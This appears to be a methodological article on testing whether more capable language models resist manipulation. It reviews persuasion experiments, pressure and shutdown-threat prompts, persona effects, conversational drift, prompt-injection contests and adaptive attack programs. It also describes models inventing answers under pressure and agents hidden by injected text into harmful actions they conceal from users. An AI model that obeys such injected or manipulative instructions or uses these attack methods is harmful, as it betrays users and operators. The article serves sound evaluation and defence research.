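
| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o pilot | Three models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
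| Tier | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Reasons before answering | No | No | Yes |
| Requests | One insult, one drug | Several insults and drugs | Six substances chosen by pilot |
| Persuasive prompts | Original | Original | Rewritten to be subtler |
| Scoring | Yes or no | Yes or no | Three levels |
| Control → persuasion | 33.3% → 72.0% | 23% → 33%, after exclusions | 35.3% → 51.3% |

In the researchers' own figures, GPT-4o mini's compliance rose by 39 points for the insult and 38 for the drug request. This gives little support to their suggestion that the earlier effect was larger partly because insulting the user is an easier request. But when Meincke and colleagues tried three more insults and two more drugs on GPT-4o mini, the average effect was 28 points. Nearly half of the gap between the 2025 and 2026 results could therefore come from which requests the researchers happened to pick.

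The change in prompts works in the opposite direction. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models often notice crude persuasion and then comply less than they would have otherwise, so the team had to disguise the pressure. With the 2025 prompts, the newer models might have shown a much smaller effect or even a negative one. This fits the idea that capable models resist better because they recognise manipulation, but the protection is limited, since the team restored much of the effect by being less obvious. Whether the newer models count as more resistant therefore depends on whether the test keeps the prompts fixed or lets the attacker adapt them.

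The GPT-4o pilot comes closest to isolating the effect of model size, because it used the same experimental set-up on two models of the same generation. Persuasion raised GPT-4o's compliance by about 10 points, compared with 28 to 39 points for GPT-4o mini. But the 10-point figure excludes 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of these, GPT-4o always complied with the control prompt, and in the other 10 it never complied with either the control or the persuasion prompt. If persuasion had no effect in all 22, the average increase across all 49 was about 6 points.

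GPT-4o complied with about 37% of control prompts when the excluded cases are counted, so it does not seem to have been much stricter than the smaller model. It was more consistent, agreeing to some requests every time and refusing others every time. That makes it harder to persuade, but a user who wants one of the insults it always gives doesn't need to persuade it. OpenAI has not published how it trained either model, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

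### Grading the pressure

Researchers can also compare models by raising the pressure in steps and seeing where each one gives in. To do this, they first need to know which part of the prompt applies the pressure. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested this with 11 models on 291 tasks that rewarded caution: declining to answer an unanswerable question, asking for clarification, or finding errors in a proposed solution. Some prompts threatened the model with a consequence such as shutdown or replacement, some ended with an instruction that ruled out the cautious response, and some did both.

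The threat alone changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points for every model. The threat and the instruction together significantly lowered accuracy for eight of the 11, by 12 to 30 points. In a separate run, the instruction paired with a harmless message instead of the threat also significantly lowered accuracy for the same eight. Without that last condition, the results could have been mistaken for evidence that threats make models less accurate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the instruction lowered accuracy more without the threat (27 points) than with it (16). Kumar suggests that the threat may have made the model more wary, which resembles the backlash against crude persuasion in the Wharton work.

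Capability did not explain which models kept their accuracy under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same accuracy without pressure, 84% and 85%, but under threat and instruction Gemini lost 16 points and Sonnet lost 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, from a smaller tier than Sonnet, did not decline. Gemma 2 2B, by far the weakest model, did not decline either, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B lost 15 points. Across all 11 models, the correlation between accuracy without pressure and the size of the drop is only about 0.15.

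Kumar attributes the two Claude models' "immunity" to Anthropic's training. That is plausible, but we can't tell from two models from one company which part of its methods is responsible. The immunity is also incomplete. On the tasks that called for clarification, Haiku lost 14 points and Sonnet 20. The drop barely shows in the overall score because those tasks made up only 11% of the total.

A 2026 follow-up to this work graded the pressure in five levels. It ran 5,470 evaluations on eight models, most of them questions about places that do not exist, such as the capital of an invented country. A model resisted if it declined to make up an answer. The average results were:

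| Level | Instruction to the model | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No pressure | 87.6% |
| 2 | Try to answer even if unsure | 90.7% |
| 3 | Answer directly, and do not admit ignorance | 64.7% |
| 4 | Always answer, and never refuse | 53.7% |
| 5 | Answer or face shutdown | 51.5% |

Resistance fell by 26 points from level 2 to level 3, the first level at which the prompt forbade the model to admit ignorance. The follow-up treats this ban as the trigger for the failure, but level 3 also changed a suggestion into an order. Testing a firm order to answer that still allowed "I don't know" would show which change mattered. The sharpness of the drop also depends on how far apart the levels are, and they may not be evenly spaced. Testing more wordings between levels 2 and 3 might show a more gradual decline.

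The test may measure obedience as well as honesty, because the instructions were in the system message, which carries more authority than the user's messages. A model that makes up a capital city is being dishonest, but it is also obeying a source that it should normally obey. Training a model to prioritize system messages over user messages could therefore improve its resistance to a lying customer but worsen its score on this test.

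Changes that seemed likely to add pressure did not always do so. When three turns of correct factual answers preceded the made-up question, resistance at level 4 was 54.3%, almost the same as without them. Commitment was the strongest principle in the Wharton experiment, so building up to a request seems to make some kinds of unwanted behaviour more likely but not others. The earlier turns also differed, because the Wharton prompts first got the model to help with something close to the forbidden request, while answering true questions correctly does not commit a model to inventing false answers.

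### The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini

At level 4, GPT-4o resisted 95.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 34.4%. With 90 questions per model at each level, chance cannot explain a gap of 61 points. The follow-up attributes the gap to scale and the amount of reinforcement learning compute "alone", on the grounds that the two models share a family and a training method.

Over half of the 61-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini existed before any pressure. At level 1, GPT-4o declined every made-up question and GPT-4o mini declined 66.7%, a difference of 33 points. Pressure then lowered GPT-4o's resistance by 4 points and GPT-4o mini's by 32. Pressure therefore affected the larger model less, by about 28 points, but the 61-point gap also includes the smaller model's existing tendency to make things up.

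The explanation also depends on facts that OpenAI has not published, including the two models' sizes and how much safety training each received. The follow-up calls the mechanism unclear, and suggests that the larger model might be better at knowing what it knows, have had more reinforcement learning, or have learned from data whose benefits do not carry over to a smaller model. Only the first is close to what people usually mean by capability. Large open-weight models also did badly on the same test. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 98.3% to 31.1%, a bigger drop than GPT-4o mini's. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, fell from 100% to 14.3%, though it had only 70 evaluations across all conditions.

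The scoring adds more uncertainty. A pattern-matching rule checked the replies for invented names, and a language model judged the replies separately. On the geography questions, their agreement corrected for chance was moderate (a kappa of 0.402), which doesn't show which scorer was right when they differed. Scoring errors could easily change the size of the 61-point gap between the two models, but they are unlikely to have created it by themselves, because the scorer would have had to treat the two models' replies very differently.

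On a smaller set of medical, legal and technical questions, agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.078). The rule missed some invented medical facts and flagged some cautious replies, so the follow-up used the language model's scores. These put GPT-4o at 100% and GPT-4o mini at 57.1%, which appears to confirm the gap, but the samples were probably small. Four other models also scored exactly 57.1%, which fits 8 out of 14 replies for each. With so few replies, a model that scored 57.1% could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 79%.

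The gap is also between models from an earlier generation, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024. In Kumar's comparison of newer models, the smaller Claude model did as well as the larger one.

### Assigned personas and refusal

A persona test needs a control in which the model has no persona. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, found that models often acted in line with their characters, but mostly because they would have made the same choice without the persona. At one point, a character who puts her own supremacy above morality backed away from a forceful act. The model also backed away when her persona was removed, so the persona cannot have caused the retreat.

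Personas can also affect resistance when nobody intends them to. Park and colleagues used no persona prompts in the manipulative sense, only harmless personalities and everyday roles such as an English tutor. These alone never made a model answer a harmful request. They did change how well existing jailbreaks worked. The researchers compared two sizes of Llama 2, a family from 2023, on the same 50 harmful requests, using an attack that adjusts its text according to the model's output probabilities. The attack success rates were:

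| System message | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2% | 14% |
| Open to experience | 14% | 38% |
| Conscientious | 58% | 14% |
| Extraverted | 16% | 18% |
| Agreeable | 10% | 6% |
| Neurotic | 44% | 22% |
| Average of 15 everyday roles | 52% | 25% |

A test with the default message would rank the smaller model as safer. Yet the smaller model was easier to attack in 13 of the 15 everyday roles, which are closer to how companies use these models. One request is worth 2 points, so small differences in the table may be chance, but the average over the roles is hard to explain that way. The reversal did not appear on two other sets of harmful requests, where the attack never succeeded against the 7B model under any of the personalities but succeeded against the 13B model 2% to 50% of the time. For those sets, however, Park and colleagues used a keyword judge that, in their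 own check, had wrongly flagged 53% of failed attacks as successes.

For each of the two models, the researchers also recorded the internal activity just before each reply and fitted an axis to separate successful attacks from failed ones. When one successful attack was compared with one failed attack, the successful one scored higher on the axis about 91% of the time in the 7B model and 97% in the 13B. Personalities that moved a model further along its axis also had higher attack success rates, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.95.

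Those correlations rest on five personalities, and some of the agreement is built in because the researchers fitted the axis to predict the same successes and failures. When they applied the 13B model's axis to the everyday roles, which they hadn't used to fit it, the correlation was 0.61. The analysis shows that activity and refusal vary together, but not that one causes the other. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) provides causal evidence from two newer models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, in which a compliant persona weakened refusal. Personas seem to act on refusal in a similar way in both sizes of Llama 2, but the strength of the effect depends on the role. A comparison of model sizes therefore needs a sample of the roles people will actually assign.

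### Drift over long conversations

In persona drift, a model gradually departs from its assigned role or usual manner during a conversation. A test that tries each manipulation only in the first message will miss any weakness that develops later. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may worsen drift, since training rewards agreeable replies and a model can agree with the user more as a conversation gets longer.

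The subject of the conversation seems to matter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked internal activity in three open models of 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters and detected drift most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy. Coding conversations stayed generally stable. But Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found drift after much longer coding sessions, using a different measure. They gave 23 models the record of a real session and then asked questions such as which programming language the model liked best. A judge rated how far each reply kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant, which disclaims having preferences, on a scale from 0 to 3. The control was meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift score is the control rating minus the rating after the real session:

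| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 0.83 | Opus 4.1: −0.05 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 0.65 | GPT-5: 0.28 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.43 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.38 |
| Mistral | Small: 0.27 | Large: 0.50 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 30B: 0.33 | Nemotron Super 120B: 0.83 |
| Cohere | Command R7B: −0.15 | Command A: 0.47 |

The larger model drifted less at the first three companies, though only slightly less at Google, and it drifted more at the other three. Testing models from only one company could lead someone to a confident but wrong general rule.

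The most striking contrast, between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1, may be partly a floor effect. After the filler text used as a control, Haiku's replies averaged 2.23 out of 3 and Opus's only 0.88. Opus was already stating preferences freely before the coding session, so it had little room to drift. This may largely explain its near-zero drift score, which Ding and colleagues call the most pressing open question in their results. The comparison between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 doesn't have this problem, because both scored above 2.3 on the control.

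All the models also read a session that a Claude model had written, so part of the measured drift may be imitation of Claude's style. The absolute scores also depend on the judge. Five judges scored a larger set of sessions and disagreed about whether average drift was positive or negative, though they agreed on which models drifted more. In a September 2026 extension, Opus 5 drifted most, by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Fable 5.1 was in between. The earlier pattern of less drift in Anthropic's larger models may not have lasted.

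This kind of drift is also different from manipulation. Nobody in the coding session was trying to change the model, and naming a favourite programming language harms no one. To test whether the two are linked, a researcher could run the same manipulative and control prompts at the start and end of a long conversation and check whether the manipulation effect grows.

### Pressure to agree

A larger model may know the right answer more often but also be more sycophantic, and so more likely to give a different answer when pushed. Kumar cites MASK, a 2025 benchmark that pressures models to lie, as finding that larger models were more accurate but less honest.

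Scoring only the final answers would mix up these two properties. The researcher should first ask each question without pressure, because a model can abandon a correct answer only if it had one. But if each model is scored on the questions it got right, a weak model faces mostly easy ones, where it may be most confident. A fairer comparison uses only questions that all the models answer correctly without pressure, and repeats them several times to exclude lucky guesses. Including cases where the user is right and the model is wrong would identify a model that keeps its correct answers only because it never changes any answer.

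Recent evidence gives little sign that competence at a task protects a model from bad advice. Robinson and colleagues tested six models from 2026 on browsing websites, choosing online purchases and selecting code changes, with and without a malicious adviser. Without advice, the models averaged between 67% and 74%. The adviser lowered their performance by an average of 41 points, with drops ranging from 28 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 48 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between performance without advice and performance under malicious advice was 0.28 and not significant.

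The researchers conclude that capability and resistance to manipulative prompts are unrelated, but they have too little data to establish that. With 18 combinations, a correlation of 0.28 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.7, and the real uncertainty is greater because each model appears three times. The six models also had nearly equal average performance, so comparing them could not reveal much of a capability effect even if one existed. A better test would include models that differ widely in capability.

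## Choosing the attacks and the strength of the attacker

The Wharton experiments suggest that a model's apparent resistance depends partly on whether the researcher reuses old prompts or adapts them to the model. Anyone comparing models therefore has to choose the kind of attack first.

### Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

A fixed set is a list of existing prompts that the researcher sends unchanged to every model. The shop owner, for example, could collect fifty messages that have tricked support assistants and try them on each model he is considering.

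In a transferred attack, the attacker develops a prompt by trial and error on one model and then uses it on another. They might test prompts on an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody else sees the failed attempts, and send only the one that worked to a shop's AI assistant.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the target responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop that a person or a program can run. The attacker tries some prompts, scores the responses, keeps the most promising prompts and uses them to write the next batch.

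| Attack | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed set | How often does the model give way to attacks already in circulation? |
| Transferred | How well does the model withstand someone who practised on a different model? |
| Adaptive | How much effort does it take to manipulate this particular model? |

The categories overlap. Most fixed sets consist of prompts that once worked on some older model, so they are transferred attacks too.

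### Why a fixed set favours newer models

Newer models have an advantage on a published set of attacks even if their developers never trained them on it. The people who compiled the set kept the attacks that worked on the models of the time and could not look for weaknesses in later ones. Newer models are usually also more capable, so tests on a fixed set can make capability seem to protect against manipulation when the difference in results comes from the models' age.

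Attacks tuned to a specific defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and chose and tuned an attack method for each. Against most of the defences, the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, while a search program that kept rewriting its attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Attack success rates rose from about 1% to over 95% against two defences that only change the prompt, by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's request.

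The experiments tested defences, not models of different capability, and used different benchmarks for different defences, so we can't use them to rank models or defences. They do show that attacks from a fixed set can have a success rate near zero against a defence that offers almost no resistance to an attacker who adapts.

### Attacks developed against one model

The best data on transfer come from a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email, and let the participant write one piece of the material the agent would read. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, did not reveal it in its reply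 to the user. Participants could revise their text after seeing the agent's responses, so they were adaptive attackers.

The researchers then took 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and reran them on all the models. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, and at least half the time when rerun on Opus. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. Opus would therefore look about average in a test that used only the first set of attacks and immune in one that used only the second.

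Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the weakest model in the contest, with 8.5% of attacks on it succeeding. But when every model faced the same pool of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini, fewer than on Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). One likely reason is that contestants who found a weakness in Gemini could exploit it repeatedly, which raised the success rate of attacks on it in the contest, whereas the pool took at most nine attacks per scenario from each model.

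Gray Swan has built a newer benchmark from these contests. Anthropic describes it in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report it published with that model in September 2026. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan removed duplicates and chose attacks that transferred well between models. This leaves out attacks that exploit one model's quirks, so the benchmark mainly measures weaknesses that models share and is less informative about what a determined attacker could do to one particular model.

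The benchmark is still biased against the models that contestants attacked, even though its attacks were chosen because they transfer to other models. Many of the attacks were tailored to the targeted models, so those models typically do worse. Anthropic therefore now reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions.

Exempting each model from the attacks developed against it would be less drastic than dropping models, but it would create a new bias. Attacks that beat resistant models transfer best, so the most resistant model would skip some of the hardest attacks while all the others faced them. Using only attacks developed against models outside the comparison avoids this problem.

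But the exclusion rule leaves other differences between models. A new model may share weaknesses with a predecessor that was in the contest. Gray Swan also gives participating developers the attacks on their own models to help them improve resistance. Developers that use these attacks may gain an advantage against similar attacks later.

This rule also excludes many comparisons between generations, because the older models were often the targets. In the rerun, the contest attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been a target, and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not. At most 369 of the 2,679 attacks (nine for each of 41 scenarios) were developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on it again in the rerun, about 36% of the other attacks also did, roughly twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Tailoring to Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore can't explain the whole gap, although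 contestants developed all the attacks on models of its generation.

Gray Swan keeps the attacks current by repeating the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. As a result, scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that attackers given 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 on a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic reports 4.8% for the same model on the 37-scenario version. In the later test, a classifier also sent some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

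### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov and colleagues used language models as the attackers, which let them vary the attacker's capability as well as the target's. They retrained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing to write attacks, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets. The attackers used up to four methods on 50 harmful requests, with about 25 tries at each request. A request counted as a success if any try worked, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

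They then fitted a line for each target:

logit(attack success rate) = k × [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

Here a and t are the attacker's and target's scores, as fractions, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The logit of x is its log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The difference in square brackets is the capability gap, which is positive when the attacker is more capable. The slope k measures how fast success rises with the gap, and b is the log-odds of success when the models' scores are equal.

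On average, these lines explained 64% of the variation in the log-odds of success (R² = 0.64). Panfilov and colleagues used a median slope of 1.73 for their forecasts, which means widening the gap by one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

The four early Llama models were the clear exceptions. The line for Llama-2-13B, for example, explained only 9% of the variation in its actual success rates. The fit was also weaker for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where each model's line explained 47% of the variation in log-odds. Both models scored higher than every attacker in the study, so the data include no attacks on them by a model that scored as high.

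A stronger target can look more resistant simply because the attacker stayed the same. The lines for two Qwen 2.5 models illustrate this, because they are almost identical: k is 2.15 and b is 2.80 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 2.05 and 2.83 for the 72-billion one. They predict these success rates:

| Attacker | Qwen2.5-7B (scores 0.45) | Qwen2.5-72B (scores 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attacker, scores 0.30 | 80% | 50% |
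| Attacker with the same score as the target | 94% | 94% |

The larger model is harder for the weak attacker to manipulate, so a shop that expects only weak attackers would benefit from using it. But the two models are equally vulnerable when each faces an attacker of its own level. If attackers improve as fast as targets, the larger model's advantage disappears.

Each line belongs to one target, whose score is fixed, so all the variation along the line comes from the attackers. The good fit is therefore evidence only that more capable attackers succeed more often. Testing whether more capable targets resist better requires comparing the lines of different targets, and this comparison does not always favour the more capable model. For an attacker that scores 0.30, the fitted lines predict a success rate of 24% against Llama-3.1-8B and 38% against the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B.

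An exam score is also an imperfect measure of an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train a weak model into a strong attacker without raising its score. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, shows how much such training can achieve. Anthropic reports results from two versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with the newer version trained for longer and on more varied attacks:

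| Target, reasoning before it answers | Older Shade | Newer Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% of attempts | 90.93% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% of attempts | 86.87% of attempts |

Opus 5 looked clearly more resistant than the other product against the older attacker, but slightly less resistant against the newer one. A classifier diverted many requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so these rates describe the products more than the models. Even so, anyone choosing between the two products would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests.

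Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the latest ones, so the attack is partly transferred, although Anthropic calls these tests adaptive. This may give the newest models an advantage. Gray Swan also trains Shade on the test scenarios, so its success rate would probably be lower in unfamiliar ones.

Human attackers are harder to place on a capability scale. Panfilov and colleagues give a human a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and forecast that people will succeed less and less often as models pass that level. But people keep learning, and the researchers note that people reuse a trick that works for one harmful request on others. A person's skill at manipulation may also have little to do with their exam scores. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that their search program succeeded 69% of the time and human contestants 100%.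 The human figure pools the efforts of everyone in a competition with more than 500 participants, so it doesn't show how one person compares with the program.

### Repeated attempts

A visitor whose first message fails can send another. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Real results can fall far below this. Gray Swan built an older benchmark from attacks in the agent competition that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes, and tested Claude Opus 4.5 and other models on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 charts the results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the numbers. The last column of the table below shows a simple alternative, which is explained after the table.

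| Tries | Measured | Formula with p = 4.7% | 63% of cases vulnerable, 37% not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula fails because 4.7% is an average over cases of very different difficulty. Attackers break the easy cases within the first few tries, and most later tries go to cases where success is rare or impossible. The last column assumes that each try has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest. It matches all three measurements closely, although other mixtures would too. "No chance" could also mean a chance too small to show up in 100 tries.

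If difficulty varies at all, the true figure is lower than the one the formula gives. Related attacks have a similar effect, because prompts that share an idea tend to fail together. The three measurements can't show how much each contributed.

An adaptive attacker could in principle learn from failed attempts and so succeed more often than the formula predicts. In Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, however, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, apart from some jumps when participants probably found an attack they could reuse. In coding tasks, an early version of Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning on 0.7% of single attempts and 17.5% of the time when it had 200 attempts, well below the formula's prediction of about 75%.

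Spread in difficulty also means that two models can swap places as the number of tries grows. Suppose model A always gives way in 10% of scenarios and never in the others, while model B has a 2% chance of giving way on each try in every scenario:

| Tries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |

B is safer against a single attempt but far worse against a persistent attacker. Researchers therefore have to compare models at the same k. If two scores were measured at different k, researchers can't use the formula to convert one to match the other, because the conversion depends on how widely difficulty varies, which a single average doesn't show.

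An attack's success rate per attempt can differ greatly from its success rate per scenario when the attacker gets many attempts. The older Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, but the program had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40.

### Setting the attack budget

Nasr and colleagues argue that a test should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. They are right for their purpose, which is to find out whether a defence works at all, because a real attacker may keep going. But in a comparison between models, an attacker strong enough to break nearly everything would hide the differences between them. The newer Shade, for example, succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios against both Opus 5 and Fable 5. A comparison therefore needs a limited attack budget that is the same for every model and large enough that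 the most resistant one sometimes fails.

A reasonable choice is 100 tries per scenario on each model, with results reported after 1, 10 and 100 tries. The one-try result applies to a dishonest seller who plants the same text in many product reviews and waits for some assistant to obey it. The 100-try result applies to a visitor who keeps coming back for the discount code. The researcher should complete all 100 tries even after a success, to measure the share of attempts that work and see which scenarios are easy for the attacker. If every attempt on one model fails, the researcher should increase the number of tries for all the models.

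If the attacker has already practised on one of the models, that model is at a disadvantage even when every model faces the same number of tries. An adaptive attacker should therefore start afresh on each model, with the same number of practice attempts, and practise on different scenarios from those in the test. Attacks in a fixed or transferred set should be developed on models outside the comparison, ideally after the release of the newest model being compared.

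The published results should also state:

- which person or program attacked, including its version and, for a language model, its own benchmark score;
- which models the attacker trained or practised on, and for how many attempts;
- what the attacker knew and saw, such as the target's instructions, its replies or a detector's scores;
- whether safeguards were on, and whether another model answered any of the requests.

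An attacker who knows how a defence works can succeed considerably more often. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that checks for injections by running the agent a second time on a harmless substitute task. Their search program beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with that information.

The researcher should run the comparison with at least two attackers of clearly different strength. If the more capable model resists the weak attacker better but does no better against the strong one, the test supports buying it for protection against casual manipulation, but not the broader claim that capability makes models hard to manipulate.

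## Separating size from training in open-weight families

If a company's larger model resists a strong attacker better than its smaller one, outsiders can't tell whether the extra parameters or the training made the difference. Open-weight families make the two easier to separate, because anyone can download several sizes, run them under identical conditions and train them further.

### Building a ladder of sizes

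The simplest design compares models of four or more sizes from one generation of one family, ideally trained on the same data. For the support assistant, the researcher would give every model the same shop instructions, visitors' messages and control prompts, then measure the manipulation effect at each size. The settings also have to match, including the message template, maximum reply length and amount of randomness in the replies.

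Other things often change with size even within a family:

| What may change | Why it matters | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation (training a model to imitate a larger one) | Small models may owe their safety, or lack of it, to the examples they imitated | Compare models of one size that learned from different examples |
| Training text per parameter | If every size reads the same text, small models get far more of it per parameter | Compare saved copies from earlier in training |
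| Post-training choices | The developer may use different settings or stages for different sizes | Apply one recipe to every size |
| Numerical precision | Researchers often compress the largest models to fit their hardware | Run one size both compressed and uncompressed |

The examples used in distillation can greatly affect how well models of the same size resist jailbreaks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* compared three 1.5-billion-parameter models, all distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning models. The average attack success rate was 28.9% for DeepSeek's own small model, but 6.7% and 1.6% for the other two, whose training examples included reasoning about safety.

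Text per parameter is harder to control, because models of different sizes cannot have both the same total amount of training text and the same amount per parameter. The Pythia models, a 2023 family built for research, were all trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is 25 tokens per parameter for the 12-billion-parameter model and about 21,000 for the 14-million one. Pythia's developer also published saved copies from throughout training. A researcher can therefore compare the finished 12-billion model with both the finished 1-billion model and the 1-billion model after its first 25 billion tokens, when it too had been trained on 25 tokens per parameter. If the larger model resists manipulation better in both comparisons, text per parameter does not explain its advantage.

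One stage of post-training can also change the results. Some developers finish with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. In the small-model comparison, MiniCPM-2B answered 19% of plain harmful requests before DPO and 46% after it. The researchers suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness without covering enough harmful requests. The first H2O-Danube model barely changed on plain requests (61% before, 60% after), but one elaborate attack succeeded against it far more often after DPO. If a developer applied DPO to only some sizes in a family, comparing those sizes would show a difference caused by training rather than size.

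*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that prompt injection succeeded 47.0% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 42.5% against the 14-billion-parameter one, which the researchers had compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Compression may explain part of this 4.5-point drop, since it slightly lowered attack success in the small-model comparison, which also used Qwen 2.5. The drop could also be chance, because the 480 test prompts reused only 40 injected instructions.

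### Crossing size with training

Comparing the different sizes in a model family shows how resistance changes across the family, but the developer chose the training for each size, so the training may differ too. To separate the effects of size and training, a researcher can make two copies of the model at each size, then give one extra safety training and the other an equal amount of training on benign data. Attacking both copies shows how much the safety training helps at each size. If it helps larger models more, size and training interact, and a developer would gain most from combining a larger model with extra safety training.

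As with manipulation effects, the answer can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or in odds. If the training lowers the attack success rate from 60% to 30% on a small model and from 40% to 10% on a large one, both rates fall by 30 percentage points, but the odds of success fall by a factor of 3.5 on the small model and 6 on the large one.

"The same training" can also mean either the same number of examples or the same amount of computation. A researcher can't match both across model sizes, because training on one example takes roughly ten times as much computation for a model with ten times as many parameters. The examples can come from a fixed list or from new attacks developed against each model, which are usually harder to resist. The final test should include attacks that the training did not cover, because a model might only have learned to recognise the examples.

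### Early evidence on injected instructions

Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse at a task. In U-shaped scaling, performance gets worse with size and then recovers. In inverted-U scaling, it improves and then gets worse.

Prompt injection was one of the first known examples of the inverted U. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One of the 11 winning tasks told a model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. After a few examples, the model was given a sentence containing a command, which it should have copied as ordinary text. The smallest models couldn't copy the sentence. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training, then got worse in every series of models as larger models began to obey the command.

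These results are only a rough guide to the effect of size. McKenzie and colleagues compared models by training computation, which depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. They also scored the probability of the correct continuation, not what the model wrote. If that probability falls from 40% to 10%, the score (its negative logarithm) worsens from 0.92 to 2.30, even if the model would most likely have obeyed the command in both cases. The worst scores among large models came from series tuned to follow instructions, at a time when such tuning did little to teach models which source of instructions should take priority.

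Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested six model families on a more realistic task: translating questions that each began with an instruction to answer the question instead. For English into German and French, GPT-3 and InstructGPT models did best at middle sizes and much worse at the largest. Llama 2 models also got worse with size, but adding one example translation to the prompt removed the decline. Two later OpenAI models also reversed the decline, and because they were the same size as the largest InstructGPT model, the reversal probably came from training.

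The translation experiment also shows how scoring can create a false trend. A reply counted as a translation if it ended with a question mark. When asked to translate out of English without an example, Llama 2 models often repeated the English question, which passed the test. Sun and Miceli-Barone found this by reading the replies and did not count those results as evidence of inverse scaling. They also rejected an apparent U-shape in the T5 models, where the score dropped suddenly because of blank output.

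### False hints

Larger models did better when the manipulation contradicted something they knew. Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions that named a wrong option as the correct answer. Their measure was the relative drop in accuracy:

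relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy with the false hint) / original accuracy

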